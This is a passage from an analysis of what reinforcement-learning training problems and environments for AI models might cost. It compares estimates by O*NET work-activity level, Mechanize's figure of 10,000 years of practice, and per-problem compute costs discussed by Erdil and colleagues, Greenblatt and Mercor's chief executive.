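problems per unit = 100 × nᵃ

where n is the average number of task statements per unit. Setting a to 0 gives every unit 100 problems, and setting it to 1 fixes the total. A value of 0.5 is an arbitrary compromise under which a unit with four times as many statements needs twice as many problems.

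| Level | a = 0 | a = 0.5 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task statements | $2.26 billion | $2.26 billion | $2.26 billion |
| DWAs | $250 million | $669 million | $1.93 billion |
| IWAs | $40 million | $257 million | $1.89 billion |
| GWAs | $4.9 million | $89 million | $1.88 billion |

The highest cost is 459 times the lowest in the first column, 25 times in the second and only 1.2 times in the third. The choice of level therefore changes the cost by at most 20% if the total number of problems is fixed.

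The choice of level matters somewhat more when the software is expensive. With $300,000 replicas and a fixed total of 5.65 million problems at $2,000 each, the cost rises from $11.3 billion by GWA to $17.0 billion by task statement, an increase of 50%. The number of simulated settings differs 459-fold whether or not the software is expensive, which matters to a company that has to build and maintain them.

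The right value of a is close to 0 if the transfer ratios within a unit are near 1, and close to 1 if they are near 0. An estimator who chooses GWAs because they make a shorter list should therefore keep the total number of problems fixed unless there is evidence that the work within each GWA transfers.

### Mechanize's estimate of 10,000 years

Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize estimate that reinforcement learning will need about 10,000 years' worth of human work. They calculate this without O*NET, from how much computing a laboratory can afford and how much practice would use that computing.

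At five minutes each, DeepSeek-R1's 600,000 problems would take 50,000 hours, or about six years of continuous work. The model's reinforcement learning used about 6 × 10²³ floating-point operations (individual computer calculations). Barnett and colleagues consider a future run with 6 × 10²⁶ operations, comparable to what developers already use for a leading model's initial training on text. That is 1,000 times as much computing, so the run would use about 6,000 years of practice if nothing else changed. They round this to 10,000 years because they are confident only about the order of magnitude.

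The main assumption that could change is how often the model repeats each problem. The calculation assumes the same number of attempts per problem, and of passes through the full set, as in R1's training. If a laboratory doubled the attempts per problem, the same amount of computing would use half as many years of problems.

These years also consist of 24-hour days, so 10,000 of them come to about 88 million hours, or 44,000 working years of 2,000 hours each. Barnett and colleagues compare the total to the effort behind products such as GTA V and Windows Server 2008, which they also put at around 10,000 years. If the product estimates are in working years, as seems likely, the training estimate is about four times as large as the comparison suggests.

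Dividing the 88 million hours equally among the units gives:

| Level | Hours of practice per unit | Working years per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Task statements | 4,650 | 2.3 |
| DWAs | 42,000 | 21 |
| IWAs | 264,000 | 132 |
| GWAs | 2.1 million | 1,070 |

More than two working years is generous for a task statement such as "Receive and place telephone calls", but it seems less excessive for one about a chief executive directing an organization's policies.

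The estimate is also a check on the 1.88 million problems in the cost calculation. Those problems would have to average 47 hours each to contain 88 million hours of work. A laboratory would need 12.5 million problems if each took seven hours, as GDPval's do, or about a billion if each took five minutes, as R1's do.

Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, puts an expert's pay at $150 an hour. If an expert took as long to write a problem as another person would take to solve it, 10,000 years of practice problems would cost about $13 billion at that rate, and 6,000 years would cost about $8 billion. These figures don't depend on the O*NET level. Only the most expensive estimates above are this high.

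Barnett and colleagues' plan to have models rebuild existing software is meant to avoid most of this cost. They mention projects that could take a person a month, and about half a million of these would contain the full 88 million hours. However, nearly all of this practice would fall under O*NET's programming occupations. The table divides the total equally to show how much practice it would allow for each kind of work, but Mechanize doesn't propose to distribute it that way.

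### The cost of computing for each problem

Laboratories also pay for the computing that a model uses while it practises. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimate this at $2,400 over the lifetime of one problem. They multiply four numbers:

500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 attempts × 5 training runs = $2,400

A token is a piece of text about as long as a short word. The price is what xAI charged customers for the output of its Grok 4 model in August 2025. Erdil and colleagues treat it as the cost of training because a company could have sold the same computing to customers. A single training run costs $480, and they assume a laboratory uses each problem in five runs, including experiments.

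Erdil and colleagues forecast the 500,000 tokens. An attempt at a SWE-bench Verified problem took about 20,000 tokens, and the most advanced training problems at the time took around 100,000. They extrapolated one year ahead from the 100,000, using Epoch AI's finding that the tokens per attempt were growing about fivefold a year. With 100,000 tokens the lifetime cost is $480, so they also give $500 as a sensible minimum price for a problem in 2025.

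They argue that it makes no sense to pay $100 for a problem and then spend $2,400 on computing for it, since a bad problem wastes the computing. They therefore predicted that laboratories would pay a few thousand dollars per problem within about a year. Foody's $2,000 for a law problem is close to that, but it isn't an average, so it can't show whether the typical problem has become that expensive.

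Greenblatt agreed with the general direction but thought the post overstated what laboratories would spend on an average problem by a factor of ten or more. He gave three reasons in an exchange with a commenter, jsd, who had pointed him to it:

- Laboratories train on many smaller problems, and models don't always use a lot of reasoning tokens, so the average attempt is cheaper.
- The prices that AI companies charge customers can easily be three times what they pay for the computing.
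- Laboratories will probably spend about ten times less on environments than on the computing for reinforcement learning, because they already have an industrial process for buying more computing and can't expand the supply of good environments as quickly.

His own estimate for a hard software engineering problem was $10 to $1,000 of computing, based on 100 to 1,000 long attempts at $0.10 to $1 each. Erdil and colleagues' 64 attempts in each of five runs total 320, which is within his range. As jsd noted, the disagreement is mostly about the cost of an attempt, which is $7.50 in their calculation.

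Removing a threefold markup reduces the $2,400 to $800, and also using 100,000 tokens instead of 500,000 reduces it to $160. Greenblatt accepted that the gap narrows for the hardest software problems. He found it more plausible that companies would pay thousands of dollars for some excellent problems than for typical ones.

In Sequoia Capital's transcript, Foody says Mercor spent about $500,000 on computing to train GLM 4.7, an open model, on 1,800 professional problems, or roughly $280 per problem. The model's score on corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%. The $280 is a little over half of Erdil and colleagues' $480 for one run, although a large laboratory's model might cost more to train and Mercor has a commercial interest in making training look affordable.

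If the total is 1.88 million problems, computing adds $4.5 billion at $2,400 per problem, $1.5 billion at $800, or about $520 million at $280. The amount is the same at every O*NET level because the model trains on the same problems however they are grouped. At $2,400 per problem, buying the lower-priced environments and training on them costs from $6.4 billion by GWA to $6.8 billion by task statement, a difference of 6%.

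Greenblatt's ratio of ten dollars of computing to one dollar of environments would leave less money for buying environments. A laboratory would spend about $240 to buy a problem that used $2,400 of computing, and $80 for one that used $800. Even if Anthropic used all of its estimated $11.9 billion a year of training, research and internal computing for reinforcement learning, it would spend about $1.2 billion a year on environments. That would pay for about half of the lower-priced estimate by task statement, or for all the DWAs nearly five times over at 100 problems each. At any level, it would pay for 1.88 million problems only if the average price per problem fell to about $630 or less.
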